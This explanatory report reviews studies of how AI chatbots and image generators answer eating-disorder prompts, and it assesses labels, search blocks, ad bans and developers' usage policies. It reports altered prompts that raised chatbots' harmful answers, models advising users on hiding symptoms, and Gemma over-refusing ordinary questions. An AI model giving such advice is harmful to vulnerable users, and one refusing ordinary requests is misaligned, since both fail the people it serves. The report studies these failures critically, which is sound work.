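The chatbots gave harmful answers to 14 of the 60 plain prompts (23%) and 40 of the 60 altered ones (67%), and the image generators gave harmful responses to 19 of 60 prompts (32%). Without the altered prompts, the total would have been 33 of 120 (about 28%). The products also differed greatly, with My AI refusing all 20 plain prompts and Bard giving harmful answers to half of them.

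CCDH counted an answer as harmful even if it included a warning, as 94% of the harmful chatbot answers did. That seems fair when the rest of the answer is a set of instructions. The choice of prompts is a bigger weakness. Most were blatant and none was meant to be innocent, so a chatbot that refused to discuss food at all would have scored perfectly. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models several times since.

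CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave researchers posing as teenagers instructions related to disordered eating, among other dangers, within minutes. Futurism reports a later CCDH comparison in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and the older GPT-4o to 52. The prompts covered several subjects, including self-harm, so these totals don't show how often the models gave harmful answers about eating disorders. Two equally safe models giving 120 independent answers each would also differ by at least this much about one time in six. But GPT-5 gave advice on hiding an eating disorder where GPT-4o had refused, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

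### Everyday questions

Real questions from people with eating disorders are often less blatant than CCDH's. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (*Generative AI for eating disorders*, 2026) collected 3,634 pre-pandemic posts from Reddit communities about eating disorders and had four models (GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral) answer each one as a supportive peer. The models' answers were longer and more polite than the answers people had posted, but also more repetitive.

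Clinicians then examined 100 of the AI answers. They found that some might reinforce disordered behaviour, some favoured weight loss, and some missed emotional cues or gave overgeneralized health advice. Every model produced some harmful content, but the study did not report an overall rate. Because the clinicians reviewed only AI answers, their review can't show whether the people on Reddit gave safer advice.

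Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, wrote their own prompts so that they could vary one thing at a time. Each prompt joined a context (what the user reveals about herself) to a request:

prompt = context + request

A context was risky if it disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading account of who was asking, and a request was risky if it sought a very restrictive diet, for example. "I want to eat well" followed by a request for a meal suggestion is neutral in both parts. "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" joins a risky context to a neutral request. By varying gender, diagnosis and wording, the researchers produced 11,712 prompts, which they gave to three small models released in 2024. Software that searched for typical refusal phrases classed this share of the answers as full refusals:

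| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models' responses depended much more on the context than on the request. Gemma refused 2% of requests for very restrictive diets when the user gave no sign of being ill, but 94% of ordinary questions from people in risky contexts. This is a serious weakness, because many people with eating disorders hide the illness or don't believe they have one. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which uses real questions from a pro-anorexia community, likewise found that high-risk answers were about twice as common when the user supplied no background.

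An eating-disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper reviewed 268 of the answers, rating them unsafe if they could plausibly contribute to harm or reinforce disordered behaviour. About 30% of the advice that Gemma and Llama gave in response to neutral prompts was rated unsafe, compared with 4% for Qwen. For restrictive requests without a disclosure, the figure was 71% for all three models. The clinician rated every full refusal safe.

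Pucci and colleagues report that the clinician found only 44.7% of the answers safe. Their breakdown by model implies that more than half were safe when refusals are included, so the 44.7% probably covers only the answers that gave advice. The software also recorded Qwen as refusing 46% and 70% of prompts in risky contexts, but the clinician's sample of 45 Qwen answers in those contexts contained no full refusals. At those rates, a random sample that size would almost never contain none, so the figures for Qwen need checking.

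People can also disagree about which replies are safe. If someone with anorexia asks whether she may eat butter, a warm "yes" might help her, or any answer might reinforce a habit of seeking permission. Treating a refusal as safe assumes the second reading is correct. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted cautioned that refusing is not enough and that a good reply also needs empathy.

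"Food noise", a term in the paper's title, normally means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues searched the answers for language that might provoke such thoughts, and found it in nearly every answer that complied with a request. The word lists include common foods and cooking methods, which almost any dinner suggestion would mention, so this finding is less alarming. It is more telling that the models gave more numbers and talked more about restriction when users mentioned calories.

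These models have between seven and nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and are far weaker than those behind today's leading assistants, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to what a user of ChatGPT or Claude would see in late 2026. Newer models may still tend to be less cautious when nobody mentions an illness.

### Recognising a disorder from a description

Newer models do very well when someone describes the symptoms and asks what is wrong. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.4's answers about two short case descriptions with published answers from people. One case described a restrictive disorder, in versions that gave the person a low, average or higher weight.

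In the first vignette, ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder every time at low and average weight, and 90% of the time at higher weight. Only 47%, 21% and 16% of human clinicians did so at low, average and higher weight. ChatGPT always recommended specialized treatment, while at most 35% of clinicians did. In the second vignette, ChatGPT identified binge-eating disorder every time, compared with 59% of members of the public, and checks with Gemini-3 and Claude-4.5 gave similar results.

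The most encouraging result is that ChatGPT showed little sign of the weight stereotype that Winecoff and Klyman's experts feared AI would spread. Clinicians, by comparison, were about a third as likely to spot the disorder in a heavier person as in a thin one.

Success in this study meant naming the disorder and recommending suitable care, so the percentages are not safety rates. The researchers also ran the same two vignettes 20 times each, which shows that ChatGPT is consistent about those cases and not that it would recognise a wide range of others. Both people in the vignettes were ill, too, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT would raise a false alarm. Suppose that a share *p* of users are ill, and that an assistant flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is really ill is

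*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people using an assistant have an eating disorder, and that the assistant flags all of them along with 10% of everyone else. Only about 17% of the people it flags would have an eating disorder, so it would be wrong about five of every six.

Symptoms are also easier to recognize in a vignette than in ordinary use. A vignette describes the relevant symptoms in a paragraph and the researcher then asks about them, whereas a user planning her meals may mention one symptom in passing during an hour of conversation about recipes.

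### Hints in a longer conversation

The company mpathic tested conversations of that kind. Its May press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), announced mPACT, a set of benchmarks for high-risk conversations. Licensed clinicians wrote multi-turn scenarios in which signs of risk were sometimes explicit and sometimes subtle. Trained clinicians then graded how well each model detected, interpreted and responded to the risk. They could mark a reply as both helpful and harmful, and the scoring gave more weight to higher-risk scenarios.

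All six models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Eating disorders are harder to notice because people describe them as discipline, fitness or healthy living, and friends often approve. GeekWire reports that in one conversation, a user casually mentioned what any specialist would recognise as a symptom, and the model called it a "smart mom move". In another, a model explained how to hide a symptom.

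GeekWire reports that the models' scores for eating disorders clustered around "a neutral baseline". A neutral average could come from consistently bland answers or from a mix of good and dangerous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fits the second pattern because it was strong on supportive behaviour but also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall and behaved harmfully least often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious signs of danger better than subtle ones. Newer models have since replaced all three.

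mpathic sells its services to AI companies, and it discloses that the models it tested may include some of its customers'. A company in that position could have a reason to flatter its customers, or to find faults that it can offer to fix. Neither the press release nor the news reports give numerical scores for eating disorders, so readers can't judge how large the differences were. Still, the general result is believable. It agrees with what Pucci and colleagues found in much smaller models, and the graders were clinicians rather than a list of keywords.

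Developers report much better results from their own tests of single requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the model gave a harmless response to 95.7% of requests that could reinforce disordered eating. The rate rose to 99.4% when the test included the instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation in its own app. The model refused none of the test's harmless requests, which were about subjects such as nutrition, recovery and body image.

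Harmful responses were more than seven times as common without the added instructions (95.7%, compared with 99.4% with them). This difference matters to any company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model, because the app includes the instructions automatically, while the company has to write its own.

Anthropic's policy experts review longer conversations about disordered eating but don't score them, and the company publishes no rate for them. Its figures for suicide and self-harm suggest that such a rate could be much lower than the one for single requests. On those topics, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations (94% in the app). The two tests use different standards, so conversation length doesn't explain all of that drop.

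The expert reviews repeatedly found that assistants calculated personal dietary figures that users didn't need. In June, Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to do this. Fable 5.1 did it less when users described bingeing or purging, but Anthropic reports that it still tended to do so when they described restriction, mostly to persuade them to eat more. Even when a figure is meant to help, the user can treat it as a limit to stay below. Fable 5.1 was also more willing than an earlier model to comment on a user's health from a photograph of her body, though the app's instructions reduced this.

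### The same answer under different tests

Suppose a user who hasn't mentioned any illness asks for a week of very light meals. The assistant says that such a diet can be a sign of an eating disorder, suggests seeing a dietitian, and then supplies the plan. CCDH's researchers would probably have counted this response as harmful, because they disregarded warnings. The software that Pucci and colleagues used would classify it as a partial refusal, although the clinician in the same study might call it unsafe. The clinicians behind mPACT could give credit for the warning and mark the plan as harmful. In the vignette study, mentioning an eating disorder and a specialist would have met most of the requirements.

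The questions also differ. Nearly all of CCDH's prompts were blatant, a quarter of those in the clinician's sample were neutral, and Anthropic wrote its own prompts and definition of harmless. The figures of 23% in 2023 and about 4% in 2026 therefore can't be read as a fivefold improvement. Assistants have probably improved at refusing blatant requests, since mpathic also found that leading models generally avoided harmful responses, but nobody has given the old and new models the same questions about eating disorders and graded them the same way.

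### What people get from asking

Pucci and colleagues point out that a chatbot is anonymous, and that people who fear judgement or can't yet admit to having symptoms find it less threatening than a doctor. In a ten-day field study that Winecoff and Klyman describe, people with eating disorders used a chatbot built on a language model and valued being able to express themselves without being judged. But the chatbot sometimes directed their attention to weight or supported their dieting, and they trusted it a great deal, which may have made them less likely to question its mistakes.

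Several experts in Winecoff and Klyman's study thought that assistants could help people notice early symptoms, or consider seeking help before telling anyone. There are too few specialists to meet demand, so for some users the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a long wait. The vignette results make the experts' view more plausible, though a model that recognises a disorder when a researcher asks about it may not raise the subject with a user who hasn't mentioned it.

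The most direct evidence of benefit comes from a different kind of chatbot, JEM, which is rule-based and follows prewritten conversations. It offers information about body image and eating disorders, along with short exercises based on psychotherapy. Sharp (2026), who helped to develop it, reports on six months of use in Australia and Canada. The 230 people who answered the main survey were satisfied with JEM and rated its usability an average of 86.5 out of 100 in Australia and 89.5 in Canada. In other surveys, users rated their mood and body satisfaction just before and just after an exercise, and the differences ranged from very small to large.

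These results can't show that JEM works. Users chose whether to take part, and those who found an exercise useless may have closed the window before the second survey. There was also no comparison group, and because people are most likely to open such a chatbot when they feel bad, many would feel somewhat better a few minutes later whatever they did. The surveys do suggest that people like using a chatbot that can't invent diet advice, and so that a service can be safe without being unpleasant to use.

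Prewritten replies can also end up praising thinness. Fitzsimmons-Craft described an earlier rule-based chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and then praised whatever they wrote. Some users named visible signs of thinness. The team found this by reading real conversations and changed the design, which is easier with a script than with a model that writes each reply anew.

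### Pictures and discovery platforms

CCDH's 2023 audit was the only one of these tests to measure how image generators respond to requests for thinness. DALL-E produced harmful pictures for 2 of the 20 prompts, Midjourney for 6 and Stability AI's DreamStudio for 11. CCDH counted a picture as harmful if it glorified unrealistic body standards, which depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, and some of the prompts were close to ordinary fitness searches. But the single word "thinspiration" produced pictures of extremely thin young women, which are hard to defend under any definition of harm.

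The same researchers looked at an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, where people were already sharing AI-made thinspiration and recommending generators to each other. One user looked forward to making "personalized thinspo" once the tools got better at faces. The tools have since become much better at this, so a repeat of the audit would need to include edits of a user's own photograph.

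Winecoff and Klyman add a few examples. Adobe's Firefly gave them uniformly thin women when they asked for attractive ones, and Google's Gemini drew a plus-sized girl when they asked for an "ugly woman". They collected these single results between December 2024 and March 2025, and left out the most extreme ones on their experts' advice. The examples show that the generators can produce such images, but not how often they do. They also reflect the generators' defaults rather than responses to requests for thinness.

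None of the tests involved an assistant on a discovery platform, and results from a text chatbot may not apply to one. Pinterest Assistant, for example, chooses pictures partly from what the user has saved. It could give a careful spoken reply to a question about healthy lunches while showing pictures of very slim women holding salads. A grader who read only the transcript would pass the response, and a tester with a new account and nothing saved might never see those pictures.

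## Do labels, search blocks and advertising bans protect people?

Labels on retouched pictures do not protect viewers' body image, and the evidence for most other measures is weak. Showing people bodies of different sizes has the best support, although researchers have mostly measured its effect within minutes of viewing. Governments and platforms designed nearly all of these measures for pictures that a person had made and published, before assistants could generate a picture of a new body on request.

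### Labelling laws

Labels are meant to tell viewers that a body isn't real, so that they stop comparing themselves with it. Israel passed a law in 2012 that requires advertisers to put a notice on any picture they have edited to make a model look thinner. The notice must cover at least 7% of the advertisement (Rodgers and Laveway, 2021, *Retouchée au Féminin*). The law also bars very underweight models from advertisements, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, a review of public health measures.

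France followed in 2017 by requiring commercial photographs to carry the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) if someone has altered the model's figure to look slimmer or heavier. Violators can be fined €37,500 or 30% of the advertisement's price. The label must be legible, but the law doesn't specify its size or position. As of 2021, Rodgers and Laveway knew of no recorded violation.

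They also found that, in six French magazines from that year, just over 30% of the advertisements showing only women carried the label, as did 20% of those showing both sexes and none of those showing only men. Readers can't tell whether the unlabelled advertisements broke the law or contained no retouching of the kind it covers.

Norway's rule is stricter. Since 1 July 2022, advertisers and paid influencers have had to label any advertisement in which they changed the shape, size or skin of a body. The Norwegian Consumer Authority counts filters and the removal of even a single pimple as retouching. If it suspects retouching, the advertiser has to prove that there was none. Make-up, flattering light and cosmetic treatments need no label. The authority defines retouching as a change made during or after the taking of a picture, which fits AI-generated models poorly because nobody photographed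 them.

The European Union's AI Act covers generated pictures as well as altered ones. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking those systems' output (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

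The EU AI Act requires companies that supply image generators to put a machine-readable mark in the pictures, which software can detect but viewers may not see. A business or professional who publishes a deepfake must also label it visibly. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes a picture of someone who doesn't exist but plausibly could, if people would take it for a genuine photograph, so a clothing advertisement with an invented model probably needs a visible label. Personal use is exempt, so a teenager who slims her own selfie and posts it for her friends doesn't have to label it, but an influencer who regularly earns money from such posts isn't exempt.

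The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) gives misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as the reasons for these rules. Body image isn't among them, so it would be unfair to call the rules a failure if they don't improve it.

### What labels do to viewers

In *Labelling fashion magazine advertisements* (2018), 340 female students viewed 15 fashion advertisements with a thin, attractive model. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no label or one of four kinds: a notice that the image had been digitally altered, a warning that such images might make women feel bad about themselves, a statement that the model was underweight, or a picture of a paintbrush. The women became more dissatisfied with their bodies, and none of the labels made a significant difference. The warning and the statement about the model's weight led women to compare themselves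 with the models more and to see the pictures as more realistic, although labels are meant to reduce both effects.

This experiment had about 68 women in each group, too few to rule out a modest benefit, such as a label reducing the harm by a third.

Reviews of many experiments are therefore a better guide. One, from Jennifer Mills's group at York University in Toronto, covered 15 studies. Labels brought no benefit in 11, some benefit in three and harm in one. If labels did nothing and each study had run a single test, chance would produce fewer than one significant result. There were four, but most such studies test several outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely. York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019) adds that some labels made body dissatisfaction worse in women already at risk. Rodgers and Laveway also considered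 a second meta-analysis, *Labels to prevent the detrimental effects of media on body image* (2020), and conclude that there is little evidence that labels protect anyone.

Labels give viewers information they lack. The 2016 article *Altered Images* describes an experiment in which more than half of participants failed to notice airbrushing in a photograph. People who believed retouching was common were no better at spotting it. But knowing that a picture is retouched doesn't seem to help, probably because viewers compare themselves with it automatically. Women in interview studies said they wanted to look like the pictures even though they knew the pictures were unrealistic.

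A label can also draw attention to the body. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women as they looked at fashion advertisements with no label, a general label or a label that named particular body parts. The women looked at the labels, and in some recordings a woman read the specific label and then looked at the part it named. However, the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they looked at any area of the body, so this is only a possible reason for labels to backfire.

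Disclaimers from the person in the picture do no better. Livingston, Holland and Fardouly (2020), in *Exposing digital posing*, tested captions in which social media users admitted their own pictures were misleading. The captions didn't reduce comparison or body dissatisfaction. Viewers also saw the women who wrote them as less warm, which gives women who care about their followers' opinion a reason not to write them.

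There is less research on labels for AI-made bodies. Telling women about AI's role did not protect their body satisfaction in the *Filtering Trust* experiment. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested several labels on 7,579 Americans, but the pictures were misleading news images. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* found that people rated a headshot as lower in quality when they learned that AI had made it, but that may not make them feel better about themselves. *How Disclosure of Synthetic Humans in Advertising Shapes Women's Self-Esteem* (Crolic, 2025) proposes that such a label could even lower a woman's self-esteem, because seeing an advertiser replace women with software may make her feel like an object.

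All these experiments test how a label affects someone who sees it. Norway also wants advertisers to retouch less, and a label that fills 7% of a skincare advertisement gives them a reason to. Experiments with labelled pictures would miss this benefit, because it would come from pictures that no longer need a label. There is little sign so far that advertisers are retouching less. CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* reports that very little seems to have changed among influencers, though that is a trade site's impression and not a count. Even if all retouching stopped, slim models would remain in the pictures, because casting them does not require a label.

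### Blocking searches and removing posts

Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr wrote rules on eating-disorder content in 2012, after a Huffington Post exposé about teenagers and thinspiration. They promised to distinguish posts that promote eating disorders from posts that support people who have them. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard argues that the two are very hard to tell apart, especially in pictures. An example of an acceptable image in Pinterest's guidelines showed a slender woman with a slogan about fitness and food. Gerrard asks whether the image would still be acceptable without the slogan and perhaps in black and white, a common style in eating-disorder communities.

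Platforms also block some searches. Pinterest, for example, shows no results for terms on its long list of sensitive searches. In June 2025, after pressure from French and European officials, TikTok blocked searches for SkinnyTok, a tag for posts about becoming very thin.

The best evidence on what happens after a platform blocks searches comes from Instagram, which had blocked several pro-eating disorder searches by 2012. In *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016), Stevie Chancellor and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), users moved to other tags, where posts mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. In the headline, Georgia Tech also says that banning words "makes it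 worse".

A higher rate of self-harm mentions among users who move elsewhere after a block doesn't establish that the block made anyone worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people post under a tag. Of these, 700 are casual users, 5% of whom mention self-harm, and 300 are committed users, 20% of whom do. The overall rate is 9.5%. If a block makes all the casual users give up while the committed ones move elsewhere, the rate in the new place is 20%, although nobody has got worse and 70% fewer people are posting. A study of posts also misses people who searched for a blocked word once, found nothing and forgot about it. That may be the main way a block helps a curious 13-year-old.

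Blocking search terms leaves other routes to the same content open. When Gerrard searched in 2018 for a common short form of "thinspiration", Pinterest still returned results. Under one of them, it recommended fitness tips and a guide to the signs of anorexia alongside posts that urged readers not to eat. Users can follow such recommendations from post to post without typing a term that a filter could block.

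The case for moderation comes mainly from comparing platforms. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) examined eating-disorder communities on Twitter (now X), Reddit and TikTok. People vented and received emotional support on all three, but content that glorified anorexia and self-harm was widespread on Twitter, where moderation was weaker and members formed tight groups cut off from other subjects. Content on Reddit and TikTok focused more on recovery.

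The researchers conclude that weak moderation lets harmful communities flourish, which is plausible. But the platforms also differ in their users and design, and some of Twitter's users may have joined because other platforms had removed their posts. If so, strict moderation elsewhere would have made Twitter look worse without reducing the total amount of harmful material.

Platforms can offer help instead of an empty page. The Georgia Tech team proposed keeping the terms searchable, linking to help organisations on the results page and suggesting recovery-related searches. Pinterest's compassionate search feature shows wellbeing exercises to people whose searches suggest distress. Meta directs people who search for eating-disorder groups to safety resources, whereas X let them search without any warning, The Observer reported. Meta also still allows posts about people's own struggles with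 eating disorders but no longer recommends them. These ideas are sensible, but the Georgia Tech team did not test its proposed help links, and people may ignore them.

### What removal costs the people who posted

People with eating disorders also use these platforms to find others who understand them. In *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) observed online eating disorder communities for two years and interviewed 20 people with a current or past eating disorder who reported that a platform had removed something they posted. Some lost material they had used to reflect on their own lives. Others lost contact with a supportive community, and rebuilding what they had lost took work. Some started again elsewhere, in smaller groups with their own rules.

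Feuston and colleagues argue that moderation also favours some accounts of illness over others. When a platform accepts cheerful stories about recovery but removes bleak accounts of being ill, people learn which experiences are considered fit to share. This is a drawback, particularly for someone who is years from recovery and has nobody to talk to offline.

Feuston and colleagues sought out people whose content a platform had removed, so the study can't show how common these losses are. It also can't show whether the removals were mistakes. A photograph of a very thin body can mean a great deal to the person who posted it, as a record of how ill she was, and still serve as thinspiration for a stranger. Limiting who sees the photograph would let her keep it, which is an argument for Meta's approach. But if a platform hides the post from everyone else, she loses some of the company she posted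 it to find.

### Pinterest's ban on weight-loss advertisements

In July 2021, Pinterest banned all advertisements with weight-loss language or imagery. It had already prohibited body-shaming advertisements and certain weight-loss products and claims. Pinterest (2022) reported that searches containing "weight loss" were 20% lower in May 2022 than in July 2021. Sarah Bromma, its head of policy, said the response showed "the true impact such a policy can have".

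The fall in weight-loss searches on Pinterest after the ban doesn't show that the ban caused it, because searches could have fallen anyway. The comparison uses different months, and interest in losing weight may vary with the season. It also begins in the middle of the pandemic, when many people had just spent a year at home. It is unclear from the announcement whether the figure is the number of weight-loss searches or their share of all searches, and the number would also fall if Pinterest lost users.

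To separate the ban from everything else, Pinterest would need a comparison group, such as a similar site or country without a ban. If *P*₀ and *P*₁ are searches on Pinterest before and after, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are searches in the comparison group, the effect of the ban is

(*P*₁ / *P*₀) / (*C*₁ / *C*₀) − 1

provided that the two would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. If searches elsewhere fell by 15%, the estimate is 0.80 / 0.85 − 1, a fall of about 6%. If searches elsewhere fell by 20%, the ban had no effect. If they rose by 10%, it reduced searches by about 27%, more than Pinterest claimed.

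The same announcement reported that searches for "quick and healthy meals" were 65 times as high as a year earlier and searches for "healthy food motivation" had increased 13-fold. Removing some advertisements is unlikely to have caused such large increases. If searches about food can change this much for other reasons, a 20% fall in searches for one phrase is not strong evidence that removing the advertisements had an effect. Some users may also have had the same goal as before but described it as healthy eating.

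Pinterest could have tested the ban properly by introducing it in some countries first, or by removing the advertisements for a random half of users for a few months. It could also have asked those users how they felt about their bodies, since a fall in searches doesn't show that anyone felt better.

There is still a good case for the ban. Pinterest profits from each advertisement and can refuse it before anyone sees it, and refusing it doesn't take away anyone's diary or friends. People with eating disorders complained about dieting advertisements to researchers at Loughborough University, and they can benefit from seeing fewer of these advertisements even without a 20% fall in searches.

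### Choosing what to see

Pinterest lets people filter some fashion searches by body type. This can help someone see a dress on a body like her own, which is useful whether or not it improves her body image. But the filter affects only people who use it, and someone drawn to very slim bodies can use it to see more of them. Varying the bodies in ordinary search results would also reach people who don't use the filter.

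Randomized experiments support showing people a wider variety of bodies. In *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, women spent 15 minutes on a memory task with photographs of other women. The researchers had altered some of the photographs so that one group saw underweight bodies, another larger ones and a third bodies in between. The pictures were otherwise identical, so differences in clothes, poses or faces could not explain any effect. The first study had 90 participants, and the second had 96 who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies.

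Women who saw the larger or in-between bodies were afterwards more satisfied with their own size than women who saw underweight ones (*p* = .006 for the two studies combined). They also judged other women's bodies, and their own, to be smaller. This suggests that pictures change a viewer's idea of normal size, not just whom she compares herself with at that moment. The memory task didn't prevent the effect, although a similar task may have distracted the students in Knight and Preston's laboratory. Because every group saw bodies, the studies can't show how much of the difference came from underweight pictures making women feel worse.

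The case for letting users avoid AI-made pictures is weaker. Since October 2025, Pinterest has labelled Pins that AI created or altered as "AI-modified" and let users see fewer of them in categories such as beauty and fashion, according to PYMNTS's *Pinterest Launches AI Shopping Assistant and Gen AI Controls* (2025). AI-made influencers seem to lower body satisfaction about as much as human ones, so replacing generated pictures of slim women with photographs of slim women probably helps users little. The "See fewer like this" option is more relevant because it can apply to what a picture shows, whether or not AI made it.

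Another idea is to show an idealized post next to an unedited one of the same person. *The “ideal versus real” social media posts increase female adults’ body appreciation* (2026) randomly assigned 265 women to see either such pairs or only the idealized versions, as pictures or videos. Body appreciation rose among women who saw the pairs, but it also rose slightly among those who saw only the idealized posts, which the researchers hadn't expected. Pairing may help, but part of the rise clearly had another cause. Women may simply have given higher answers the second time, and the study had no group that saw posts unrelated to appearance to test this.

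### Training viewers

Training tries to change how people react to pictures instead of changing the pictures. *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image* (Ladwig, Schönhals and colleagues, 2025) tested a programme on women with elevated symptoms of eating disorders, a group that most experiments leave out. A psychotherapist or a psychologist in training led small groups through four weekly online sessions of about an hour each. Participants learned to spot edited pictures, let go of thoughts about their appearance, value what their bodies can do and argue against the beauty ideal.

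The women looked at 30 fitspiration posts from Instagram before and after the programme. The posts raised their dissatisfaction by 0.77 points before the programme and by 0.26 points after it. Women on a waiting list still reacted about as strongly as before. Eating disorder symptoms also fell in the trained group (*d* = −0.72) and were then lower than in the waiting-list group (*d* = −0.53).

Of the 157 women randomly assigned, only 84 were in the main analysis, and a third of the training group dropped out after the sessions had begun. An analysis that included everyone gave a similar pattern, but it relied on estimates of what the missing women would have reported. The difference between the groups' final reactions to the posts was not significant on its own (*p* = .069). The women also knew which group they were in, and those who had spent four evenings on the programme may have expected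 to improve. The researchers did not check whether the gains lasted.

Research on other digital programmes is mixed. *Digital Interventions for Improving Body Dissatisfaction in Children and Emerging Adults*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled three studies of body satisfaction with 1,157 participants. The average effect was 0.86, which would be large, but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 1.89. The studies disagreed so much that the average means little. A common measure of disagreement is

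*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

where *k* is the number of studies and *Q* measures how far their results spread. If only chance separated the studies, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, or 2 in this case, and *I*² would be near zero. It was 98%, which implies a *Q* of about 100. Without one study, the effect was 0.29 (0.04 to 0.55), a small benefit and probably a more realistic one. *Altered Images* likewise reports that successful school programmes had small effects that didn't always last.

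### The measures in order of evidence

The measures below are ordered by how well the evidence supports a benefit for viewers' body image or eating. If they were ordered by the amount of evidence, labels would be near the top.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Likely effect on viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing varied bodies | Several randomized experiments | More satisfaction than after slim bodies, at least briefly |
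| Training | A small trial in women with symptoms, and mixed results from other programmes | A small to medium benefit for those who finish |
| Search blocks and removal | Comparisons of platforms, studies of posts, interviews | Probably less casual exposure, with losses for some patients |
| Paired ideal and real pictures | One randomized experiment without neutral posts | Perhaps a brief benefit |
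| Banning weight-loss advertisements | One company's before-and-after figure | Unknown, though fewer such advertisements |
| Body-type filters and AI controls | Inference from experiments on other pictures | Depends on what users choose |
| Labels | Many randomized experiments | None on average, and sometimes harm |

Training ranks second, after showing varied bodies, though it could reasonably come first because it is the only measure here that researchers have tested on symptoms in people with eating disorders. It ranks lower because nearly half the women in that trial were missing from the main analysis, while the experiments on varied bodies agree with one another and lost few participants. A platform can also vary the bodies in its results without any effort from users, but it can't put hundreds of millions of people through four hours of group sessions.

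## What rules now govern generative assistants?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Pinterest all have rules against helping people with eating disorders to harm themselves. Most of their more detailed rules, on dieting advice, beauty standards and comments about bodies, protect only teenagers, and the law is similar. An adult who asks a shopping assistant to show the same coat on thinner and thinner models may not be breaking any rule, and the company that supplies the pictures may not be either.

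### What developers prohibit for everyone

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit using the company's services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". The current version has been in force since 20 November. The ban applies to adults as well as teenagers.

OpenAI's policies include two further bans that protect only minors. Nobody may use its services to promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to minors, or to shame or stigmatize their body type or appearance. An app that criticized adults' figures would break the policies only if it also broke another rule, such as the ban on harassment.

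Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further for adults. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Eating disorders have their own entry, separate from suicide and self-harm. Another entry prohibits content that promotes "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type", which includes ranking or critiquing people's bodies by size. The policy covers individuals, businesses that build on Anthropic's model Claude, and those businesses' customers. A developer who used Claude to score adults' selfies by figure would therefore break the rules. A catalogue that shows only slim models is a harder case, because Anthropic doesn't define when idealization becomes harmful.

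Usage policies regulate users, including those who are ill. Anthropic's policy prohibits asking for methods of restricting food or purging, and the company may warn, limit or suspend users who break it. Someone with bulimia could in principle lose access to an assistant that might have encouraged her to see a doctor. However, Anthropic says a blocked answer isn't by itself evidence of a violation.

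Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations, including treatment for mental health conditions, before a business passes them on. A meal plan to treat anorexia would need this review, but a week of light dinners for an ordinary shopper probably wouldn't. The requirement therefore gives the least protection to people who have never mentioned their illness.

The 2024 version of Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app classes eating disorders as a form of self-harm and bars Gemini from giving instructions for them. This rule is narrower than a ban on promoting eating disorders, because a picture can glamorize thinness without giving instructions.

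Meta also groups eating disorders with self-harm. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) quotes Meta's technical report on Llama 2, an older model that outside developers could download. The report lists both among the harms that training was meant to reduce. Meta's Community Standards, which govern posts on Facebook and Instagram, have a single section for suicide, self-injury and eating disorders.

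Pinterest's community guidelines group eating disorders with suicide and self-injury, and restrict content that encourages any of them, whatever the user's age. They deal mainly with what people post, so they are a poor guide to how an assistant should describe someone's body aloud.

| Company | Where eating disorders appear | Rules on adults' body image | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | With self-harm for all users, separately for teenagers | Only the general ban on promoting disordered eating | Same ban, plus consent for edits of real people |
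| Anthropic | Their own entry | Ban on harmful idealization, ranking and critiquing | Same rules as for text |
| Google (Gemini) | Within self-harm | Ban on instructions | Same guidelines as for text |
| Meta | With suicide and self-injury | Ban on promoting eating disorders in posts | Covers posted pictures |
| Pinterest | With suicide and self-injury | Ban on encouraging eating disorders | Covers posted pictures |

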